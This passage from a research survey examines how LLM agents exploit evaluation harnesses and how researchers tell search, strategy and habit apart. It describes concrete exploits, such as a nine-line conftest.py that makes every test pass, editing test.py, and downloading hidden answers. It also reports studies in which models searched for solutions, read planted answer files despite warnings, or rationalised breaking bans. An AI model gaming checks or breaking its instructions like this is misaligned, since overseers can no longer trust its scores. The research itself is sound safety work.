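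In about a month of testing V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, AFuzz worked through about 750 old reports and found 40 bugs, three of which others had already reported. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, found none in 72 hours, but it ran for much less time. Google also fuzzes V8 continuously, so there should be few bugs left that Fuzzilli can find.

One of the 40 resembles the FFmpeg bug. A V8 compiler stored a count in 16 bits, and a program with 66,000 branches leading to one point exceeded the limit. A long JavaScript function had triggered the seed, a similar mistake in a different V8 compiler. The new bug needed WebAssembly, another language that browsers run. Mutating the old test program would not have produced the new one, because the two programs share only the general idea of the mistake.

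The old reports seem to help AFuzz find bugs. With a budget of about $1,000 at each of three levels of reasoning effort, it found nine bugs in total with the reports and two without them. These numbers are small, and so are the differences between the pipeline designs that Park and Yun compared.

Luck also plays a large part. Park and Yun took the seeds behind 21 bugs and ran the best pipeline on each seed five more times. It found the bug again in 32 of 105 attempts, or 30%, and found 15 of the 21 at least once. If every bug had the same 30% chance, the expected number would be

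$$21 \times \left(1 - 0.695^5\right) \approx 18.$$

We would expect the lower result if some bugs are much easier to find than others, as in fuzzing, although a difference of three could also be chance. Even when an agent searches with a purpose, the number of bugs it finds can be hard to predict.

### Fuzzing a scorer

An evaluation harness is also software, so a developer can search it for flaws before any agent uses it. The hard part is finding an oracle, a way to detect that a flaw has been triggered, because a scorer that accepts a wrong answer does not crash.

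Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses a form of differential testing to get around this. The method, verifier fuzzing, starts from tasks with known answers and generates many kinds of altered answers. The checker under test and a stricter checker both score each altered answer, and the program logs every decision. An answer that the first checker accepts and the stricter one rejects is a possible exploit. For `median`, a fuzzer could replace the function with code that only prints the expected results, then check whether `test.py` and a hidden set of tests each accept it.

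Ray built faulty checkers for three kinds of task. They accepted 83% of the wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. These rates are weak evidence about real scorers, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the altered answers to trigger them. Math-verify, an existing open-source checker for mathematics, did better, accepting 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct number appeared somewhere in the text but was not marked as the final answer, so whether accepting them was a flaw depends partly on how a flaw is defined.

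A search can exploit such checkers with very little information. Ray ran two searches, neither of which had any model of how the faulty checker worked. The first received only the checker's verdicts, and in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials it found an exploit within two attempts. It used a fixed pool of answer templates, which helped it much as a dictionary helps AFL. The second search kept high-scoring templates and mutated them. Its arithmetic answers ended with an average reward of 0.97, although the stricter checker accepted only 15% of them.

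Verifier fuzzing can't find flaws that the stricter checker shares, because the log shows no disagreement when both checkers accept a wrong answer. A broken checker can also look strict. In one of Ray's tests, the validator jsonschema rejected all 80 faulty tool calls only because it could not parse any of them.

### Agents and static analysis as auditors

BenchJack, the auditing system of Wang and colleagues, uses the score itself to detect flaws, so it needs no second checker. It instructs a coding agent to get the highest possible score without solving any task. If the agent succeeds, the harness must have a flaw, much as a program that crashes must have a bug.

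The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the scorer handles data that an agent can influence. It then searches for flaws using the eight classes and simple scanning rules, which can find, for example, every place where the scorer executes text as code. These rules miss logic errors, so the agent also reads the code. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point and improves it.

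Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and built exploits that reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten. One of the simplest exploits targets SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software. The harness restores the known test files before scoring but leaves other files the agent has added. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads any file called `conftest.py`, and nine lines in such a file can change every result to a pass.

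Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. One benchmark-wide flaw can matter more than dozens of single-task flaws, so the total of 219 is a poor guide to how vulnerable the benchmarks are.

Wang and colleagues also had a second agent repair the flaws and then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a large share of tasks remained exploitable because the scorer still ran in an environment that the agent could change. On four benchmarks with better isolation, up to three rounds of repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a different search still might, as with a fuzzer that has stopped finding crashes.

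*BenchShield* describes a scanner that looks for flaws without running an agent or building an exploit. It draws a graph of the files, programs and permissions in a task and marks what the agent controls and what should stay hidden. It then follows these marks through the graph, a method called taint analysis. In the `median` folder, the agent can write to `test.py`, the harness runs `test.py`, and the score comes from its output, so the scanner would report a path from the agent to the score. Language models label files whose role is unclear from the code.

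The paper compared the scanner with BenchJack on tasks where annotators had already identified exploits. The table gives the share of exploits each system found in at least one of five audits. For a "full chain", the system had to identify every type of weakness in the exploit. For the "same route", it also had to name the particular channel the exploit used.

| Benchmark | Full chain: BenchJack | Full chain: *BenchShield* | Same route: BenchJack | Same route: *BenchShield* |
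|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 27% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 56% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 43% |

The new scanner did better throughout, but the comparison probably exaggerates its lead because the researchers translated BenchJack's findings into their own categories and switched off the stage in which BenchJack builds and tests an exploit. Even the new scanner identified fewer than half of the routes on Terminal-Bench 3, the most varied set. A single audit found 29% of them on average and five together found 43%, so repeated audits of the same task find more routes, just as repeated fuzzing sessions find more flaws.

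### Which harness flaws mutation can reach

A mutation-based fuzzer can find a harness flaw only if its mutations can produce the exploit and something can detect that the pass was undeserved. If the exploit has several parts, the fuzzer also needs some feedback along the way.

| Flaw | Could mutation produce the exploit? | What would reveal the undeserved pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer treats a crash or an empty file as a pass | Easily | Any pass, if the submission contains no solution |
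| The scorer accepts the right number anywhere in the answer | Easily | A stricter checker |
| The test program loads a file that the agent can add | Only with the file's name and suitable code in a dictionary | Any pass, if the solution is known to be wrong |
| The hidden answers are available online | Not by altering submissions | A record of where the answer came from |

The third row is a version of the four-byte problem. A fuzzer guessing the eight letters of "conftest" would face $26^8$ possibilities, about 209 billion, and would get no signal when only some of the letters were right. It would also have to write working code for the file. An agent familiar with Pytest already knows the name and can write the code, whether it reasons its way to the exploit or recalls it.

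The case in the last row is harder for any automatic search to detect. *BenchShield* describes a task in which an agent had to work out which customer records belonged to the same customer. One agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Another did the work honestly and received the same reward. Both submitted files had the right name, format and content, so no test of the files could tell the two runs apart. To identify the first run as an exploit, an auditor has to know what the downloaded files were and that the agent was meant to infer the matches from the records.

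*BenchShield* describes this kind of gap as one of "semantic adequacy", meaning whether the evidence a benchmark accepts shows what it is meant to show. All six isolation methods it examined left these gaps, as well as flaws in which the scorer turns an error into a pass. A fuzzer should find many of the error-handling flaws by submitting garbage input, so understanding the scorer's purpose matters much more for finding the gaps in semantic adequacy.

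### What instructed searches leave open

Anthropic's agents were prompted to look for vulnerabilities, and BenchJack is prompted to look for exploits. Their results show that agents can find flaws by reading code, forming a hypothesis and testing it, so a harness exploit that looks planned may well have been planned. But this doesn't establish that an agent with an ordinary task would start looking for flaws. In EleutherAI's experiments, two models found new exploits equally often when asked to, but one of them rarely found any when it wasn't asked.

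Unlike an agent being evaluated, BenchJack reads the whole benchmark before it writes an exploit. The exploit must use only information and actions available to an agent during the evaluation, but an agent limited to these and working on a task might never find it. BenchJack's results are therefore better evidence of what a harness permits than of how often agents will exploit it.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it also take different abilities. Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn the Firefox bugs it had found into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Many harness flaws need no such skill to exploit. For example, an agent that has found an editable `test.py` can exploit it with one line of code.

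A failed search can be more informative than a successful one. If an agent can't find a particular flaw in many attempts when told to look, it is unlikely to have found that flaw by planning during an ordinary task. If it still exploits the flaw in an ordinary task, a habit from training or a lucky edit becomes a more plausible explanation. If it finds the flaw easily when asked, planning, habit and luck all remain possible explanations.

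## Measuring goal-directedness in an agent's behaviour

To tell whether an agent planned an exploit during an ordinary task, researchers need to know what it predicted, which they cannot observe directly. They have therefore proposed ways to infer goal-directedness from behaviour, and some also examine a model's internal states. Different measures give different results for directed fuzzers and learned habits, which are the most important cases to distinguish from strategy.

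### How well a goal predicts behaviour

One approach compares an agent with an optimal policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and an optimal policy achieves the goal as well as possible. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the comparison into a number. In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, but makes mistakes, can predict its moves with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An observer with no such assumption has to use 0.5. The measure is the average gain in the logarithm of the predicted probability:

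$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues also ran an experiment in a small simulated grid, where the goal-directedness score of an optimal policy fell as they enlarged the goal area. When many policies would succeed, success is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. Exploiting a harness that treats every crash as a pass is similarly weak evidence, because almost any broken code would pass.

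A goal-directedness score depends on which outcome the researcher measures. If that outcome is the agent's own action, any agent that always does the same thing gets the maximum score. For example, an agent that edits `test.py` in every folder gets the maximum score for editing `test.py`, but we can't infer from that score why it does so.

An agent may also fall short of the optimal policy because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a given goal:

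$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of random actions, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result expected if the model made full use of its abilities. In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains a random error. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and full use of its measuring ability would give 17 cm. Its score is then 0.5.

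To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers tested each ability separately, for example by asking the model only for the height of one block. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little.

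The two models EleutherAI tested show how this measure could apply to exploits. They found new exploits about equally often when asked to, but at very different rates when not asked. If the rate on request represents a model's full ability and random actions would find no exploits, GPT-OSS scores about 0.7 (25% divided by 35%) and Qwen less than 0.15. This stretches the definition, however, because Everitt and colleagues measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt, and the prompts in the ordinary runs didn't ask for exploits.

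### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that links each input to an output, while an "agent" acts to achieve some goal, with occasional mistakes. In this terminology, an LLM agent can turn out to be a device. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

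where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities of the observed actions under the agent and device explanations.

One test used a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was far more likely. When it went straight to one balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as likely as the device explanation. The agent explanation was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even a poor route to such a remote place is unlikely without a goal.

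For a harness, suppose that an agent makes six probes, each time editing one of four files. Only one file affects the score, and it changes between probes: over the six, two of the files each matter twice and the other two once. The scorer's code shows which file matters. The simplest device ignores this code and edits each file with some fixed probability. If it edits file $i$ a total of $T_i$ times, averaging over all possible sets of probabilities gives

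$$M_d = \frac{3! \; T_1! \, T_2! \, T_3! \, T_4!}{(6+3)!}.$$

The agent explanation assumes that the goal is a higher score and averages over all possible error rates. If $k$ of the six edits hit the right file,

$$M_g = \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{6-k} \times \frac{1}{7} \times \frac{1}{\binom{6}{k}},$$

where the factor of 1/3 reflects the three wrong files that a mistaken edit could hit.

| Behaviour over six probes | $M_d$ | $M_g$ | Probability of "agent" |
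|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the right file each time | 1/15,120 | 1/7 | 99.95% |
| Always edits `test.py`, which matters twice | 1/84 | 1/8,505 | 1% |
| Always edits `test.py`, in a harness where it always matters | 1/84 | 1/7 | 92% |

The comparison distinguishes an agent that follows the scorer from one that repeats an edit regardless of the scorer. But it misclassifies a habitual agent whose edit happens to succeed every time. In that harness, a planning agent and a habitual one would make the same six edits, so no calculation based on those edits could distinguish them.

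The result also depends on which inputs the device's rule can use. If the rule can respond to the filename in the scorer's code, $M_d$ for the top row rises from 1/15,120 to 1/1,600. The comparison still strongly favours "agent", but the odds fall from 2,160 to 1 to about 230 to 1. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the probability as subjective. Their comparison also has no separate explanation for search. A random path in their grid fitted both explanations badly, and the comparison gave "device" a probability of 92%.

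### Whether a different effect would change the action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises Orseau and colleagues' approach for considering only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

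Their example is another mouse, this time on ice. It chooses left or right, but slips in the opposite direction 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the mouse slipped 75% of the time, the two numbers would swap, and choosing left would be better. A mouse that knows about the change and still chooses right is not choosing for the sake of the cheese.

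The test works only if the mouse knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell people about a change in ordinary language, and a researcher can tell an LLM agent in the same way.

This definition often excludes a system trained by reinforcement learning, because once training has fixed its policy, the system will usually adapt only if someone retrains it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, which resembles a learned habit. But a language model with fixed weights can respond to what it reads during a run, so it may be goal-directed about one exploit and habitual about another.

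### Behaviour combined with internal states

A futile exploit, such as the edit to the Lean cache, may come from a sensible plan based on a mistaken understanding of the harness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates a model's understanding of its environment.

Researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from empty to maze-like. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It did equally well when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed a grid, or swapped its start and goal, so it wasn't relying on a preferred direction or layout.

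Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit was interfering with otherwise goal-directed behaviour, and a single label for the whole run would hide either the habit or the goal-directedness.

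The researchers then trained small classifiers to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The classifiers identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed map. Many mistakes may have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

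This result calls for caution because a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. Altering activations to test whether the model used this information changed its choices only when the intervention covered every layer at once. The activations contain information about the map and upcoming moves, but the experiment did not establish how the model uses it.

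### Whether goal-directedness is an objective property

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that none of these methods measures a property of the system itself. It holds that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and that a different model would give a different score.

Part of the argument is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. Similarly, an agent that edits `test.py` might be aiming to pass this test, to earn reward, or to finish the task the user set, and any of these goals would lead to the same edit. Another part is that when agents respond to each other, each one's best action depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This would be a serious obstacle to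 measuring the goals of agents that share a message board.

They also doubt that researchers can read goals from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about language models, because the networks were very simple and the classifiers saw only their weights. Arghal and colleagues, by contrast, recovered task information from activations.

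Describing an agent as goal-directed can help predict its behaviour even if the description depends on the observer. An agent that edits `test.py` to raise its score should switch to another file once it learns that the score depends on that file instead, whereas an agent acting from habit should keep editing `test.py`. Unlike a summary of past behaviour, these descriptions make predictions about situations that nobody has tried yet, and either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

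In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent's actions. Goals inferred from behaviour can therefore support predictions, but only within limits, and the assumption fails for an agent that acts purely from habit.

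Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. For someone auditing a harness, then, whether the agent "really" wants the score matters less than whether it will look for another flaw after a repair. It is still hard to infer the agent's goal in detail from its behaviour, because an agent seeking reward and one trying to please its user may behave identically until a situation arises in which only one of them would cheat.

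### What stated reasoning adds

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* this reasoning usually included a rationale for the exploit. A written plan can include information that behaviour doesn't show, such as the expected effect of an edit and the alternatives the agent rejected. Researchers can also test the plan against the agent's behaviour. If an agent writes that it is editing `test.py` because the score comes from that file's output, it should stop editing the file when the score comes from somewhere else.

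An agent's written plan may be incomplete, however. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studied exploits so simple that a model can carry them out without writing any reasoning. In one setting, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas only when the user's history showed that they trusted AI. A model trained by reinforcement learning learned to treat the two groups of users differently, but its reasoning rarely explained why. Across three settings, models that exploited the reward often mentioned the exploit only inconsistently. An agent's failure to mention a strategy is therefore poor evidence that it had none, particularly when the exploit is a one-line edit.

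The researchers also let a language model improve another model's written instructions instead of training its weights. The resulting instructions described the exploits much more consistently, and deleting those descriptions reduced the cheating. But in most of these experiments, the researchers had asked the model writing the instructions to look for exploits.

A plan may also come after the choice it appears to explain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that is fixed before the model starts to reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such commitments in two small models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision with high accuracy from activations recorded before the first word of reasoning.

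They then altered the activations to push the models towards the opposite decision, which reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The models often justified the new choice in their written reasoning. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music. After the intervention, it mentioned the same mismatch, then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

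Other experiments found that reasoning does affect the decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports on a model that decides whether to intervene. A classifier that predicted this decision from the model's activations scored 0.66 before the model reasoned and 0.98 afterwards, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score before reasoning was barely better than that of a classifier that used only the text.

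*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct test on agents that sometimes obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The researchers kept the beginning of an agent's reasoning and regenerated the rest several times. On banking tasks, one model's decision was forming while it wrote. The first 30% of its reasoning accounted for 36% of the variation in what it did, and the first 70% accounted for 62%.

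The difference may be partly due to the kinds of decision tested. Whether a tool fits a request is often clear from the request itself, while the banking test used only cases in which the agent could go either way. If so, a written plan should be more informative about a long exploit, where each step depends on what the agent has just found, than about an edit it could have made without thinking. This is only a reasonable guess, because these experiments on when decisions form did not involve harness exploits.

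A developer can trace the actual causes of a fuzzer's behaviour. AFL can record which seed it chose, how it mutated that seed and what coverage resulted, and its source code contains the rule behind each choice. A fuzzer gives no account of its reasons that could be incomplete or made up afterwards, so the lack of a stated plan in its log is not evidence of how it works. The causes of an LLM agent's behaviour are hidden in its weights and activations, and any account it writes of its reasons is more behaviour to explain.

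### The measures applied to a directed fuzzer and a habit

AFLGo and a model that edits `test.py` by rote are useful cases for testing a measure of goal-directedness, because neither plans the way a goal-directed agent should. AFLGo is a fuzzer that favours inputs whose execution comes close to a chosen location in the code.

| Measure | AFLGo | Habit of editing `test.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to a goal (MacDermott and colleagues) | Directed in its choice of seeds, random in its mutations | Directed wherever the edit works |
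| Use of abilities (Everitt and colleagues) | Near the maximum | Near the maximum wherever the edit works |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Usually "agent" if the edit always works, "device" if it often fails |
| Response to a changed effect (Kenton and colleagues) | Agent, if the target can change | Not an agent, unless the training process counts |

Everitt and colleagues' measure is the least suitable for AFLGo. The fuzzer applies its whole procedure every time, so it has no unused ability and would score near the maximum for any target. Orseau and colleagues' comparison also has trouble with AFLGo, because "give more energy to inputs with a smaller distance" and "get close to the target" are about equally simple descriptions. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case for the same reason.

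The three measures that rely on observed performance all misclassify the habit in harnesses where the edit works. Auditors find most exploits in these harnesses, because an edit that fails attracts less attention. Only Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies the habit correctly there, because it depends on what the model would do if the edit stopped working.

The same definition overstates how goal-directed AFLGo is. When AFLGo is given a new target, it recalculates its distances and favours different seeds before running any new input, so its schedule does depend on an outcome. But it responds only to the kinds of change its developers provided for. If someone announced that crashes at the target no longer counted, AFLGo would continue as before, whereas an LLM agent could read the announcement and change its plan. A successful response to one change is therefore weak evidence of a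 general strategy, much weaker than successful responses to several unrelated changes.

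## Experiments that separate search, strategy and habit

If an agent edits `test.py` because it expects a higher score, it should stop when the edit no longer raises the score. Researchers can test this by changing either the harness or what the agent knows about it. The table gives predictions for seven changes to the `median` folder, assuming an agent that normally exploits the folder by editing `test.py`.

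| Change | Broad search | Goal-directed strategy | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice states that `test.py` no longer counts | Tries the edit, then drops it when the score does not rise | Leaves the file alone | Makes the edit anyway |
| Two files are equally easy to edit, but only one counts | Starts with either and ends with the one that counts | Starts with the one that counts, after reading the scorer | Edits the familiar one |
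| The agent cannot read the scorer | Little change | More probes or fewer exploits | Little change |
| The agent gets no score before it submits | Succeeds only by luck | Little change if it can read the scorer | Little change |
| The harness locks `test.py` but has a new flaw | Finds the new flaw after many failures | Finds the new flaw with few probes | Tries the locked file or works honestly |
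| A document gives false information about the scorer | Little change, because feedback decides | Follows the false information | Little change |
| The instructions forbid the exploit | Depends on what the agent still tries | Stops, or looks for an exploit that the ban omits | Continues, unless the ban suppresses the habit |

Most of these changes distinguish one explanation from the other two. For example, hiding the scorer should hinder only an agent that is strategizing, and withholding feedback should hinder only one that is searching. A ban is the least informative change because each explanation allows several outcomes, but it takes only a sentence in the prompt, and researchers have tested it more than any other.

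### Forbidding the exploit

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode tested how 22 models from seven providers responded to bans. They used 23 tasks from the benchmark Cybench, in which an agent must attack a vulnerable program and retrieve a flag. The agents could search the web, where solutions to these tasks are available. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, which produced 1,518 logs. The researchers audited all of them but excluded 23 from the results because one model had barely acted.

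The first prompt did not mention cheating. The standard ban prohibited searching for the solution online or looking for the flag in the agent's own environment. The severe ban listed the prohibited actions in more detail and included a warning that any violation would mean automatic failure. "Infrastructure probing" in the table means looking for the flag or for evaluation files in the agent's own environment.

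| | No ban | Standard ban | Severe ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with infrastructure probing | 15 | 29 | 20 |

More agents passed honestly under the bans, so some of those that cheated without a ban could evidently have solved the task. Claude Opus 4.8 changed the most, going from cheating attempts on 65% of tasks to none under the severe ban. This rules out a habit so rigid that no instruction affects it, but a weaker habit is still possible, because models are also trained to obey prohibitions and that training may have overridden the tendency to search for solutions.

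As web searches became rarer, infrastructure probing made up a larger share of the cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have redirected some of the cheating, as would happen if the agents were strategists looking for another route when one was blocked. But the share would also have risen if the agents had two separate habits and the ban mainly suppressed the more common one.

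The evidence that agents switched at all is weak. An increase from 15 runs to 20 could easily be due to chance. The 29 runs under the standard ban include 12 from Google's two models, one of which had unusually long sessions in that condition. The other models' counts were 13, 17 and 17, so their probing stayed almost level while their web searches fell.

Seven models probed the infrastructure under the severe ban but not without a ban. Chance could explain most of this too. Suppose that all 22 models probed at the same constant rate, which averages 35/44, or about 0.8 runs per model and prompt. The probability that a model shows no probing under the first prompt and some under the last is then

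$$e^{-0.8} \times (1 - e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.25,$$

so we would expect five or six such models even if the ban had no effect on probing.

Kouremetis's (2026) blog version of *Every Model Cheats* reports that the bans made four models cheat more. The full paper finds these increases indistinguishable from noise. With one run per task and prompt, a model's results can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance.

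The seven runs in which an agent mentioned the severe ban and then broke it are more informative about individual agents, because these agents had not overlooked the instruction. They may have judged the risk worth taking, or they may have broken the ban out of habit.

Gomez found a clearer example of how the mix of hacks can change without agents switching from one kind to another. A policy against reward hacking, combined with a channel for reporting defects, reduced hacking from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%. Test-file edits rose from 41% of cases to 79%, even though their number fell from 35 to 15, because hardcoding fell more, from 50 cases to four. All the remaining cases came from two Gemini models, so the change in the mix also reflects which models were still hacking.

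### Warnings that do not name the exploit

Banning a named action may suppress only that action. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested whether a warning also works against an exploit it doesn't describe. The researchers added an `admin` folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. A monitor recorded every access to these files.

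Five models attempted each task without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The first warning said that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it. The second mentioned an information leak, the third banned files with solutions or tests, and the fourth banned reading the contents of `admin`. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

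| Model | No warning | Vulnerability | Information leak | Solutions and tests | `admin` folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

With Gemini excluded, the vaguest warning reduced the overall rate from 33% to 18%. The warning affected more than the exploits it named, as we would expect if the agents understood it and applied it to what they found. But it also included an instruction to be cautious, so some agents may have explored less and never found the folder. The monitor cannot distinguish an agent that found the files and left them alone from one that never saw them.

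Gemini accessed the files more often after the vaguest warning, although with fewer than 90 runs per condition the difference could be chance. In one of these runs, it considered whether using the reference solution was the vulnerability the warning referred to, then decided that it was legitimate problem-solving. A warning can fail because a model interprets it narrowly, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that a habit overrode the warning.

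In one run, GLM-5.2, told not to read the contents of `admin`, reasoned that running the scripts there might still be allowed. It had already run them by then, so it may have drawn the distinction between running and reading to justify the action afterwards, rather than searched for a loophole beforehand.

Agents sometimes access the files openly, and it isn't always clear that the user would object. When there was no warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full solution, then disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. The monitor counted this as a hack, just as it would have if the model had copied the solution secretly.

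The same models behave very differently with other exploits. Roth and colleagues also ran four of them on *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating. All four cheated on at least 78% of tasks, but on *EvilGenie* they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the `admin` folder and the lowest on *ImpossibleBench*. Separate habits for separate exploits could explain this, as could a strategy of hardcoding a contradictory test as the only way to pass while treating reading a solution as an avoidable shortcut.

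### Shortcuts that agents recognise

In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), the flaw is in the data. An agent writes a program that makes predictions from a table. The program gets one score on a public test set and another on hidden data that lack the flaw. A much lower score on the hidden data suggests that the agent exploited the flaw.

One task has several rows for each "entity", such as a customer or a device. The value to predict is

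$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ contains the measured features, $\beta$ their weights, and $b_e$ an offset specific to entity $e$. The features contain no information about the offset. Because the same entities appear in the training and public test data, an agent can average each entity's known values and so capture the offset. The hidden data contain new entities, for which these averages are useless. A second task has near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50% except by luck.

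Seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, according to two judge models that saw both scores. A rule against leakage and similar shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average, though GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%. The cheating rate was 56% whether or not agents were asked to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it.

Most agents were aware that they were taking a shortcut, at least by the time they wrote about it. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as cheating contained signs of awareness, such as naming the shortcut. In about a third of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its method was valid but still submitted the result.

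The agents recognized the shortcut, which is evidence that blind search doesn't fully explain their behavior, but they could have found it by search and understood it later. Their instructions were to change the program, run the scorer, keep any improvement and undo everything else, which is close to a fuzzer's loop.

Such a loop can inflate a score without any insight. In the smallest version of the coin-flip task, the public test set has 20 rows. A random guesser gets at least 15 of them right with a probability of 2.1%, so the chance that the best of 100 independent guessers does so is

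$$1 - (1 - 0.021)^{100} \approx 88\%.$$

Agents cheated least, in 16% of runs, on the task whose shortcut required only repeated guessing. They cheated in 83% of runs with shared entities and 73% with near-copies, where the shortcuts required some understanding of the data.

An agent that recognises an exploit may still be using it out of habit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes a similar case, in which a model recognises a mechanism as a reward hack but rationalises its own use of it. The agents in *BAITBENCH* also had an instruction to get the best public score, so some may have followed that instruction over the warning.

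*BAITBENCH* and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* both plant a known flaw that is easy to find. They therefore measure an agent's willingness to use a flaw more than its ability to discover one, and are weak evidence about how it would find a flaw that nobody had planted. EleutherAI's models differed sharply in both willingness and ability.

### Changing what an exploit earns

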